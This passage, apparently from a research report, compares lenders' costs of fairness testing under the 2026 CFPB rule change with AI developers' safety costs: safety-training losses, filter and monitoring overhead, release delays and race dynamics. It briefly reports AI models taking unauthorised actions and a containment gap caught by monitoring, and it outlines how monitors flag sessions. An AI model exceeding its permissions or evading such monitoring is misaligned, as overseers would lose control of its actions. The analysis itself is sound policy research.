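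Opponents replied mainly by pointing to that gap. *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), which opposes the change, argues that the CFPB could not produce "a single concrete example" of the harm it described. It also cites cases in which testing for disparate impact led lenders to adopt fairer and more inclusive practices.

The interviews give some support to each side. If executives could reject an alternative model over a tiny loss of accuracy, the law was not forcing lenders to use much worse models. Lenders also adopted machine learning widely while the old regulation was in force. But the firm that skipped testing for models built on ordinary credit data gave its modellers a reason to avoid unusual data, which would have brought more scrutiny. Deterrence is therefore plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it, and it could be anything from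 trivial to larger than the measured costs.

### What the 2026 rule changed

A CFPB rule in force since 21 July 2026 removed references to an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, from Regulation B, the agency's credit regulation. It also added a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such a test. Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral-looking variable as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

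The bureau relied mainly on the wording of the Act, which it said refers to discrimination but not to effects. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this question. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

About 12,000 banks and other deposit-taking institutions and 482,000 other lenders are subject to the regulation. The CFPB expected abolishing the requirement to save them money on testing, validating and auditing models, examining alternatives, and training staff. It estimated that adjusting to the change would cost each lender no more than about $5,600 to $9,600 once, but it did not estimate the savings, so the main official document on abolishing the requirement has no figure for what the requirement cost. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews major rules for Congress, also records in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) that the bureau lacked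 the data to quantify the savings.

The CFPB also argued that harm to borrowers might be very limited, because other laws still discourage practices with a disparate impact. Consumer advocates objected that this was inconsistent with the promised savings. The bureau answered that lenders could save money but might not, and that some savings, such as those on examinations, would occur anyway. The advocates have a point about model testing, because lenders would save little on it unless they stopped searching for fairer models, and borrowers would then lose that protection.

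#### The duties that remain

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, so mortgage lenders still have a federal reason to test their models. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans like Upstart's, the remaining pressure to test comes mostly from state law and from private lawsuits under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the courts will interpret.

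Some states are moving in the opposite direction from Washington. California's legislature passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing, according to *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026). New Jersey adopted a disparate impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, has asked a federal court to strike it down, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The same tension led lenders to separate their modelling and testing teams.

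Two lawsuits challenge the federal change:

- The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two firms that test lending models sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime. The two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).
- The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

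### What lenders have done since

Black and colleagues note that by July 2026 the CFPB had in effect stopped reviewing lenders for disparate impact. If participants were right that lenders do this work because of examinations, they should have begun cutting back before then. Other agencies have also pulled back, including the Federal Trade Commission, which stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

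Some early evidence suggests that clients are cutting back on testing, but it comes from companies with a stake in the outcome. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the testing firms BLDS and SolasAI allege that clients have cut spending on their services. SolasAI also says that other potential clients paused contract negotiations because they expected the rule, and that it had to delay raising capital.

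To sue, these firms have to show that the rule harmed them. Their complaint gives no client names or amounts, and they filed it almost two months before the rule took effect. A client that spends less on an outside firm may have stopped looking for fairer models, or it may have moved the work to its own staff. The allegations are consistent with what one would expect from the interviews, but they can't show how many lenders have stopped looking.

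Lenders' retreat from special purpose credit programmes, which favour disadvantaged borrowers, is better documented. In *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*, Place (2026) reports that some banks had dismantled their programmes before federal regulators issued guidance against such programmes in August. This shows that banks can react to political signals before a formal ban, but it is weak evidence about model searches, because the government moved to forbid many of those programmes, whereas the new rule only removes a reason to search.

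Lenders may still worry that searching for less discriminatory models is legally risky. The CFPB suggested that disparate impact liability could lead lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies. The testing firms fear that the CFPB will next treat their analyses as unlawful, although they deny that the analyses encourage anyone to treat applicants differently by race. Stopping the search is also risky, because a court could overturn the CFPB's rule or a later administration could reverse it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that relied on an official rule in good faith, even if a court later rejects the rule, but it does not protect them from claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

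The CFPB expects lenders to keep reviewing their models because reviews can reveal profitable customers. That is plausible when a search finds a model that is both fairer and more accurate. But the prospect of finding profitable customers gives lenders no reason to adopt an alternative that loses money, especially if their rivals have stopped considering such models.

No published study yet appears to show whether lenders have kept, reduced or abandoned their searches since the rule took effect. The question will also be hard to answer from public data. Mortgage lenders must report their decisions together with applicants' race, but the change matters less for them because they still face disparate impact claims under federal housing law. For most other loans, lenders publish no such records. The clearest evidence would probably come from interviewing the same kinds of staff again about how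 many alternatives they tested, and how many their employer adopted, before and after the change.

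## What competition does to a firm that bears the cost

If a lender adopts a fairer but less profitable model and its rivals don't, it may lose customers as well as money on each loan. The damage depends on both its market and the size of the cost.

### Two firms with different costs

In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling published a simple model of competition between two firms. Customers are spread evenly along a street of length 1, with a firm at each end, and each customer buys from one of the two. Travelling the whole street costs a customer t. In lending, t stands for whatever makes people reluctant to switch lenders, such as habit, paperwork or an existing account.

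Suppose it costs firm 2 an amount c to serve a customer, and costs firm 1 c + d, where d is the cost of a requirement that only firm 1 meets. A customer at distance x from firm 1 compares p₁ + tx with p₂ + t(1 − x), where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. These are equal at

x = 1/2 + (p₂ − p₁) / 2t,

which is also firm 1's market share. Firm 1 chooses p₁ to maximise (p₁ − c − d)x, and firm 2 chooses p₂ to maximise (p₂ − c)(1 − x). Each firm's best price depends on the other's:

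p₁ = (p₂ + t + c + d) / 2
p₂ = (p₁ + t + c) / 2

Solving these together gives p₁ = c + t + 2d/3 and p₂ = c + t + d/3. Firm 1 therefore earns t − d/3 on each customer and has a market share of (t − d/3) / 2t, so its profit is

(t − d/3)² / 2t,

as long as d is below 3t. At that point it has no customers left. The table shows the results for a cost of €3, with profits per customer in the whole market.

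| | Reluctant to switch (t = €10) | Quick to switch (t = €2) |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's profit with equal costs | €5.00 | €1.00 |
| Costlier firm's profit | €4.05 (−19%) | €0.25 (−75%) |
| Costlier firm's market share | 45% | 25% |
| Rival's profit | €6.05 (+21%) | €2.25 (+125%) |

The costlier firm loses slightly more money where customers are reluctant to switch (€0.95) than where they switch easily (€0.75). But the same cost is more dangerous in the second market because the firm has less profit there to start with. If each firm also had fixed costs of €0.50 per customer in the market, the costlier firm would survive in the first market and close in the second.

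A simple estimate, with prices and customers held fixed, is a loss of €3 on half the market, or €1.50. The actual loss is smaller because the firm passes two-thirds of the cost on to its customers and its rival raises its own price by €1. For small costs, the loss is about two-thirds of the simple estimate. If an experiment found that a fairness constraint cost 4% of profit, the estimate under this model would be just under 3%.

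If both firms bear the cost, both prices rise by €3, profits do not change, and customers pay the whole cost. This result assumes that nobody stops buying when prices rise, and it applies only to costs that grow with the number of customers. A second modelling team costs the same however many loans a lender makes, so it doesn't change the most profitable price. Each lender therefore pays for its own team until one of them leaves the market.

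Although a shared cost leaves profits unchanged, each firm would gain by avoiding it alone. Where customers switch easily, a firm that stops complying while its rival continues raises its profit from €1.00 to €2.25. The same incentive appears in models of races between AI developers. To deter a firm from dropping compliance, a fine would have to cost it more than €1.25 on average. Zhang's calculation of fines leaves out such effects on rivals.

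### How easily customers leave

Borrowers may be fairly slow to switch lenders over small differences in interest. Low, Lanning and colleagues (2020) found in *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation* that many US car buyers respond much less to finance charges than to the price of the car. But car dealers often arrange these loans, and a dealer might notice a difference between lenders that the buyer would miss.

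Investors are probably quicker to leave than borrowers, which was part of Upstart's argument against its monitor's standard. A platform like Upstart also competes for the money it lends, so it can be in a weak position even if its borrowers are loyal.

In some markets, customers respond to errors directly. *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* (2019) models two firms whose market shares depend on their error rates, with a "competition exponent" a for how strongly customers react. In a standard formula of this type, firm 1's share is

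e₂ᵃ / (e₁ᵃ + e₂ᵃ),

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates. If firm 1 makes errors 11% of the time and firm 2 makes them 10% of the time, firm 1 has 48% of the market when a is 1 and 28% when a is 10. High values suit services such as vision systems for self-driving cars, where customers demand very few errors. A borrower rarely knows a lender's error rate, so in lending accuracy works mainly through prices and through who gets approved.

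### Refused applicants go to the less accurate lender

Some borrowers are more profitable than others, unlike the customers in Hotelling's model. A lender that predicts less accurately than its rivals therefore ends up with more of the borrowers those rivals didn't want, which economists call adverse selection.

Suppose, as before, that a repaid loan earns €10 and a default loses €40, so a lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Of 100 applicants, 50 are safe, with a 95% chance of repaying, and 50 are risky, with a 70% chance. Two lenders each receive half of each group, and anyone refused by one lender then applies to the other. At first both lenders can tell safe applicants from risky ones, but then a new requirement prevents one of them from doing so. All its applicants now look alike, with an average repayment chance of 82.5%, so it approves everyone.

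| The constrained lender | Safe loans | Risky loans | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the requirement | 25 | 0 | €187.50 |
| After, with its own applicants only | 25 | 25 | €62.50 |
| After, with its rival's refusals too | 25 | 50 | −€62.50 |

A test on the lender's old applications would give the second row and predict that the lender stays profitable. Those applications don't include the 25 risky people who come over from the rival and turn the profit into a loss.

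Raising the interest rate may not solve the problem. Even if all its safe borrowers stayed, the lender would have to earn €11.06 on each repaid loan, instead of €10, to break even. But the rival still offers those borrowers the old rate, and if they all left, the lender would need to earn €17.14.

The same process makes a fairness ratio harder to reach. In the earlier example with groups A and B, reaching an adverse impact ratio of 0.80 cost the lender 5.6% of its profit. If the lender had half the market and also received everyone its rival refused, most of whom are in group B, its ratio would start at 0.50 instead of 0.625. Reaching 0.80 would then cost it 12.9% of its profit. Both figures are for a lender that is allowed to treat the two groups differently.

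How much of this happens depends on how many refused applicants try again and on what the next lender can see. Eccles and Siciliani (2022) study credit registers, the shared databases in which lenders look up borrowers. If a register records requests that another lender refused, the next lender can infer the refusal and may be less willing to lend. They show that whether a register records these requests can substantially affect competition, consumer welfare and lenders' incentives to invest in better screening.

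A fairer model does not always attract borrowers who are likely to default. Upstart's Model 2 would have given defaulters little extra reason to choose Upstart, because it was no worse at identifying them. A lender with better data on group B, such as rent records, would gain good customers whom its rivals had wrongly refused.

### Why a firm might invest less in accuracy

The calculations so far treat the accuracy of each model as fixed. *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Fu, Aseri and colleagues, 2022) lets the firm choose how much effort to put into its model, and compares two rules. *Equal treatment* requires one cut-off for everybody. *Equal opportunity* requires the firm to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group, using separate cut-offs if necessary.

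With effort s, defaulters' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 − γs, and repayers' scores from γs to 1. More effort therefore reduces the overlap between the two. The number γ is smaller for the protected group, so the firm learns less about that group's members from the same effort.

The next table shows an example in which γ is 1 for the regular group and 0.5 for the protected group. The groups have the same default rate. If the firm lent to everyone, it would gain €80 from repayers for every €100 it lost on defaulters. Given the cost of effort, the most profitable level of effort under equal treatment is 0.40.

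| | Equal treatment | Equal opportunity, same effort | Equal opportunity, firm chooses effort again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Regular repayers approved | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Protected repayers approved | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Protected defaulters approved | 25% | 42% | 19% |
| Profit, with equal treatment at 100 | 100 | 11 | 53 |

If the firm put in the same effort, the rule would help the protected group as intended, but losses on the extra defaulters would take most of the firm's profit. Improving the model also brings in less money under the rule, because each time the firm can approve more regular repayers, it must approve the same share of protected repayers, along with defaulters it can't tell apart from them. So the firm does better by cutting its effort and approving fewer people in both groups. Fu and colleagues describe the rule as a "tax" on learning.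 The computer scientists who proposed equal opportunity in 2016 had expected it to make firms invest more.

#### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that lending to everyone in either group would lose money. In the example, protected repayers are worse off only if lending to their whole group would earn less than about €91 for every €100 lost. If that lending broke even, the firm would not reduce its effort.

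The result fits markets where most applicants are poor risks. A lender that receives many applicants its rivals have rejected could be in this position, but many lenders are not. In all seven datasets that Kozodoi and colleagues used, approving everyone would have been profitable with the returns they assumed.

The firm in the model also has only one kind of effort available, which always improves predictions more for the regular group. A real lender can buy data that mainly help it assess the protected group. The rent records in the earlier example were data of this kind, and they were worth more to a lender with a fairness constraint than to one without. Whether a rule raises or lowers investment therefore depends on which group the available improvements help.

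Fu and colleagues trained several models on 3,776 loan applications from the crowdfunding platform Prosper. The best was 73% accurate for men and 65% for women, which they offer as evidence that models learn less about some groups. This supports the assumption that accuracy differs between groups, but it doesn't show that a lender that tried to close the gap would fail.

Fu and colleagues extend the result to perfect competition, where many identical firms follow the same rule and earn no profit. Effort is again lower under a stricter rule. But the proof assumes that firms earn the same income from each good borrower under every rule, so it doesn't account for lenders charging more instead. It also doesn't cover a firm whose rivals are exempt.

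#### Competition and the cost of screening

Competition can reduce investment in accuracy even without a fairness rule. If a screening system costs €300,000 a year and saves €2 per applicant, it pays for itself at a lender with 200,000 applicants but not at one with 100,000. Yannelis and Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets*, argue that lenders in crowded markets therefore screen less, which leaves all of them with riskier borrowers and can raise interest rates. They find support for this in US credit records of subprime car loans.

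This is fairly good evidence that market structure affects lending, because it comes from real loans. But it compares markets with more and less competition, not lenders under different fairness rules. It suggests that the fixed costs of fairness testing would burden lenders with small market shares the most.

### Fairness rules for interest rates

A rule can also limit how much interest rates differ between groups. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, work out how such limits affect profit and welfare. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, cite the 2022 paper as a study of a competitive credit market, but it models a single seller without competitors.

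Applied to loans, their model has two groups, each with 100 people who might borrow €100 for a year. Lending costs 10%, including expected defaults. The highest rates people would accept are spread evenly from 0% to 20% in the first group and from 0% to 50% in the second. "Borrowers' gain" is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay.

| Largest gap allowed | Rates charged | Lender's profit | Borrowers' gain | Total welfare |
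|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 15% and 30% | €925 | €463 | €1,388 |
| 6 points | 17.6% and 23.6% | €809 | €713 | €1,522 |
| 5 points | 30% for everyone | €800 | €400 | €1,200 |

A limit of six points raises total welfare, although the first group pays more than before. With a limit of five points, the lender makes more profit by charging everyone 30%, which nobody in the first group will pay, and the second group gets no reduction. Cohen and colleagues prove that when demand is linear, as it is here, a little price fairness raises welfare, but too much can leave the seller and its customers worse off.

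Other definitions of fairness have different effects. For example, requiring the same share of each group to buy always lowers welfare in the paper's linear model, because the seller raises the price for the keener group to reduce its purchases.

These results may not carry over to a market with several lenders. The single lender can charge the second group 30% on a loan that costs 10% only because no competitor undercuts it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Regulation* similarly argues that a monopolist can use better data to extract more from its customers, whereas competing firms may use the same data to win customers from each other.

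A price rule can weaken that competition. *Fairness Regulation of Prices in Competitive Markets* analyses two firms with loyal customers and a rule against charging those customers more than new ones. Such a rule can discourage firms from undercutting each other when competition is intense, one of its authors explains in UNSW Business School's *How banning loyalty penalties can help*.

For example, each firm might earn €10 from each of its 100 loyal customers. It could win 50 of its rival's customers by offering them a price that earns it €6 per customer, which would add €300. If the rule makes it offer its own customers the same price, it earns €400 less from them, so it doesn't make the offer. A fairness rule that binds both firms can therefore raise their profits at their customers' expense.

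*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) comes closest to modeling fairness policy in a competitive credit market. It simulates five lenders and a regulator that uses machine learning to design a tax policy. The learned policy raised social welfare by 15% compared with unregulated competition and by 22% compared with a simpler, linear policy. The linear policy therefore left welfare about 6% lower than no policy, even though it improved fairness. The results suggest that the design of a rule matters a great deal, but the percentages depend on invented lenders and borrowers.

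### Fair lenders in an unfair market

A lender may pay for a fairness constraint without making the market fairer. In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025) measure fairness by looking at the people in each group who would repay a loan and calculating what share of them get at least one offer.

Suppose a town's only lender wrongly refuses 20% of the people who would repay in both group A and group B, and a second lender with the same error rates arrives. For group A, the lenders use different data and make independent mistakes, so only 4% of repayers (20% of 20%) are refused by both. For group B, they buy the same model from an outside company, so they refuse the same people. As a result, 96% of group A's repayers can get a loan, but only 80% of group B's can. Each lender meets the equal opportunity standard, but the second lender's arrival has created a gap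 of 16 percentage points between the groups.

In general, the gap between the groups is

σ₁σ₂ × |ρ_A − ρ_B|,

where ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions about the repayers in a group. For a lender that refuses a share β of repayers, σ is √(β(1 − β)). More accurate models shrink the largest possible gap. A gap can also arise if both lenders serve all of group A but their customers in group B overlap less.

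Gradwohl and colleagues used about 890,000 Lending Club loans to test how often making each lender fairer makes the market as a whole less fair. They trained pairs of models to represent competing lenders, then adjusted each model to be fairer. With 300 training loans, the market became less fair in almost 80% of runs. With 100,000, it became less fair in 16% to 30% of runs, depending on how the two models differed. In a fourth experiment, where one lender served only part of the market, the problem disappeared with 100,000 training loans.

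The experiment shows that the problem is possible with realistic data, but it is weak evidence about actual discrimination. The data did not include race or sex, so it compared people with and without a mortgage. The main results also cover only how often the gap grew, not by how much. In the one run reported in detail, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points, which few borrowers would notice.

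### Do borrowers move to less regulated lenders?

If fairness rules raise a lender's costs, some of its business should move to lenders that don't bear those costs. No published study appears to have measured whether this happens.

Research on other lending rules shows why theory alone can't settle the question. Melzer and Schroeder (2015) examined limits on interest rates in the US market for subprime car loans. Supporters of such limits expect lenders to charge less, and opponents expect them to refuse risky borrowers. Neither prediction accurately described what happened. Lenders and sellers can adjust in other ways. For example, a dealer that also arranges the loan could charge more for the car, though how well that works would depend partly on how much less buyers respond to finance charges than to the car's price. The study is useful because it examines a real market, but an interest-rate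 limit is a much blunter rule than a duty to look for a fairer model.

The changes of 2026 may make a direct test possible. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule while federal regulators have abandoned theirs, so researchers could compare personal loans on either side of the state's borders before and after July 2026. They would need data on where people in each group borrowed, at what rate, and whether they repaid. Lenders publish little of this data outside the mortgage market, and a lender that uses one model nationwide might lend the same way on both sides of the border.

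## What the lending figures say about the cost of making advanced AI safe

AI developers also give up performance, computing power and time to meet requirements, many of which they set themselves. The *safety cost* of an AI system is whatever its developer gives up to make it safer. Some researchers call this the alignment tax or safety tax and have measured parts of it directly.

### Capability lost in safety training

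*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If J₀ is a model's score on reasoning tests before safety training and J its score afterwards, the tax is

max(0, J₀ − J).

This tax is similar to the cost of a fairness constraint, but it is measured on the model that a particular training method produced, not on the best model that meets the requirement. A poor training method therefore gives a large tax, just as the worst fairness methods cost lenders far more profit than necessary.

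*Safety Tax* (2025) tested open models after reasoning training, which had made them less safe. Further training on examples of refusals restored their safety but lowered accuracy on reasoning tests by 15.16 percentage points for DeepSeek-32B and 14.64 points for LIMO. A different set of safety examples seems to have lowered DeepSeek-32B's accuracy less, but it also removed fewer harmful answers.

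These losses are about as large as the worst in the fairness experiments, and the estimates have similar weaknesses. The researchers added safety in a separate step at the end, so part of the loss may come from the order of training. They also measured the loss against a model whose safety had just deteriorated, and a company selling to the public might not release such a model.

Other researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. One method covered in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the model learns to be safe. SAVeR² first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier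 methods had reduced the loss but left a slight one. The 15-point loss is therefore better evidence of the effect of a simple method than of an unavoidable loss from making a model safe.

A slight loss of accuracy can matter more to an AI developer than to a lender, because an AI agent may take a hundred steps to finish one task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the task, the agent finishes 37% of its tasks. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, it finishes 13%. A benchmark of short, separate questions would show the same drop in accuracy as a loss of one percentage point.

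### Filters and monitoring

Developers also run filters, separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That means refusing 3,800 more requests per million, most of them presumably harmless. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that checks every exchange with a filter that needs little computing and sends only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. The system used a fortieth of the computing of the researchers' baseline filter and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

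Averages like these can hide a high refusal rate for a few users. If 2% of requests concern biology and all the extra refusals fall on them, an overall extra refusal rate of 0.38% means the filter blocks 19% of biology requests. At 0.05%, it would block 2.5%.

Monitoring checks the model's own actions, such as attempts to reach systems it has no permission to use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used for the model runs being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. Simple detectors read the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use much more computing.

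The overhead of such a system depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose the detectors add 1% to the computing, and investigating a session takes five times as much computing as the session itself. The total overhead is then 11% if the detectors flag 2% of sessions for investigation, and 21% if they flag 4%.

A developer with a fixed number of chips can't offset a 20% overhead by buying more computing, so it completes a sixth less of the monitored work. OpenAI was so short of computing in September 2026 that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

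The 20% applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors, so it would equal 2% of the company's total computing if OpenAI monitored a tenth of that total, and 10% if it monitored half. The monitored share has probably grown. By November, OpenAI monitored its most advanced models in most internal and external uses, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

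### Delay

Lending studies rarely measure delay, which seldom costs a lender much. If a new model would raise an annual profit of $20 million by 1%, delaying it by a month costs about $17,000. An AI model may have only a few months before a better one replaces it. If it would bring in an extra $500 million a month for six months, until a rival releases a better model on a fixed date, a month's delay costs $500 million, a sixth of the total.

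OpenAI delayed work or releases several times in 2026:

- In June, the US government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.
- In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold.
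- From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after its monitoring found a gap in containment.
- On 28 September, it confirmed that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

The September pause may have affected some work for longer than eleven days. OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

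OpenAI has not put a figure on these costs. It wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They were arguing for rules that would bind their rivals too, so they had a reason to stress the cost.

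The publicly visible delays were fairly short. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August it was slowing the model's release. GPT-6 Astra was on sale within five weeks. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). A pause also wastes less time than its full length if staff and chips can do other work in the meantime.

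### Safety that customers pay for

Safety can also bring in money. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) points out that the safety tax may be small or even negative where only safe products sell. Its example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

Some evidence from language models supports this. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without that training. But the training mostly taught the model to do what users asked, which customers notice at once, so the result is weaker evidence about safeguards that prevent rare disasters.

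GPT-6.1 Astra is a more recent case. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent useful, and customers who give an agent access to their email or bank account would probably pay for one that stays within its permissions.

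OpenAI had more demand than it could serve when it halted new subscriptions in September, which suggests that the August pause had not driven customers away. It doesn't show that the pause attracted them, since they may have wanted the new model.

Customer trust also gives AI developers a reason to prevent only the harms that customers suffer or hear about. A company that uses an AI model to write software loses nothing directly if the same model helps someone attack a hospital. As with lenders' bias testing, customer goodwill alone may not be enough to make developers invest in safety. No published study appears to have isolated how much revenue an AI developer gains by being safer.

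### Where the comparison with lending holds

Lenders can often find a fairer model with little loss of accuracy because many models predict about equally well. AI developers also seem able to limit the loss of reasoning ability from safety training, since it depends on which safety examples and training method they choose. But while the lender in the earlier example could train 5,000 candidates for under $7,000, an AI developer can hardly train a second frontier model just to compare it with the first. It can try many variations only in the later, cheaper stages of training.

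Better methods reduce the cost in both fields. Anthropic's filters became much cheaper in about a year, and better data or a better search can likewise make a fairness ratio cheaper to meet. But a lender's target, such as an adverse impact ratio of 0.80, stays the same from year to year, whereas AI developers need more safeguards as their models become more capable. Their total cost can therefore rise even as each safeguard becomes cheaper. In August, OpenAI already required monitoring for training and tests in which its advanced models used tools. Once it judged that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

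The two fields also have similar arguments about how much loss to tolerate. Upstart and its monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model could lose, and OpenAI has not published a number for the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet", according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. But lenders that would tolerate no loss of accuracy took whatever fairness they could get within that limit, whereas OpenAI insisted on a level of safety and gave up capability. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help.

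At AI companies, as at lenders, the executives who answer for commercial results make the final decision about whether the loss is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee.

The lending evidence is most worrying where it concerns outside supervision. Lenders told researchers that they tested for disparate impact largely because examiners might ask. AI developers have relied more on their own promises, which they can withdraw. In February 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the training of models it could not control. It defended the change partly by discussing what would happen if only one developer paused.

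OpenAI's pauses, however, are evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down for safety without an examiner forcing it to. But they followed security incidents, so they are little evidence of what a developer would do before anything had gone wrong. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Both companies slowed some releases but continued development.

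### Where the comparison fails

A regulator can calculate a lender's adverse impact ratio from its approval records, but no comparable statistic shows that an AI system is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before major training runs, but describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

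Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.03%. That rate would still allow up to about 300 failures in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that real tasks resemble the tests.

A lender can say how much profit it would lose by reaching a ratio of 0.90. An AI developer can say that monitoring adds 20% to its computing, but not how much safer the monitoring makes its system, or how much more it would need to spend to make the system safe enough.

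Harms are also more limited in lending. A bad loan costs the lender at most the loan and the expense of recovering it. A discriminatory model can seriously harm many people, but a court or regulator has time to correct it. A very capable AI system might cause far more damage than its developer could pay for.

Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 100,000. It is worth $100 million to society. A developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth at most $10 million to the developer. If it costs $50 million, a developer that cares only about money will do without it, even though the cost is half the benefit to society.

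Finally, a small lead may matter much more in AI than in lending. A lender whose model is 1% less profitable than its rival's usually keeps most of its customers, as in the two-firm example. An AI developer that falls slightly behind might lose far more, especially if the leader can use its models to speed up its research.

### When small safety costs are still dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied the extreme case, in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

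A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's abilities, and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That would give the runner-up an expected value of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

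s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that satisfies this. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it takes 30% of full precautions and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

Full safety means giving up one unit of ability, which is 1/μ of the range of abilities. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for teams with maximum enmity.

| Cost of full safety, as a share of the range of abilities | Disaster risk: two teams, no one's ability known | Disaster risk: two teams, all abilities known | Disaster risk: five teams, all abilities known |
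|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 50% | 0% | 42% | 67% |
| 20% | 0% | 19% | 39% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 22% |

Lowering the cost of safety reduces the risk in every column, but with five well-informed teams the risk remains substantial even when full safety costs only 10%, because the top two teams are often nearly tied. With five teams, there is a 41% chance that the leader's advantage is smaller than the cost of full safety. Reducing the enmity to 0.5 would lower the risk in the bottom right cell from 22% to 12%.

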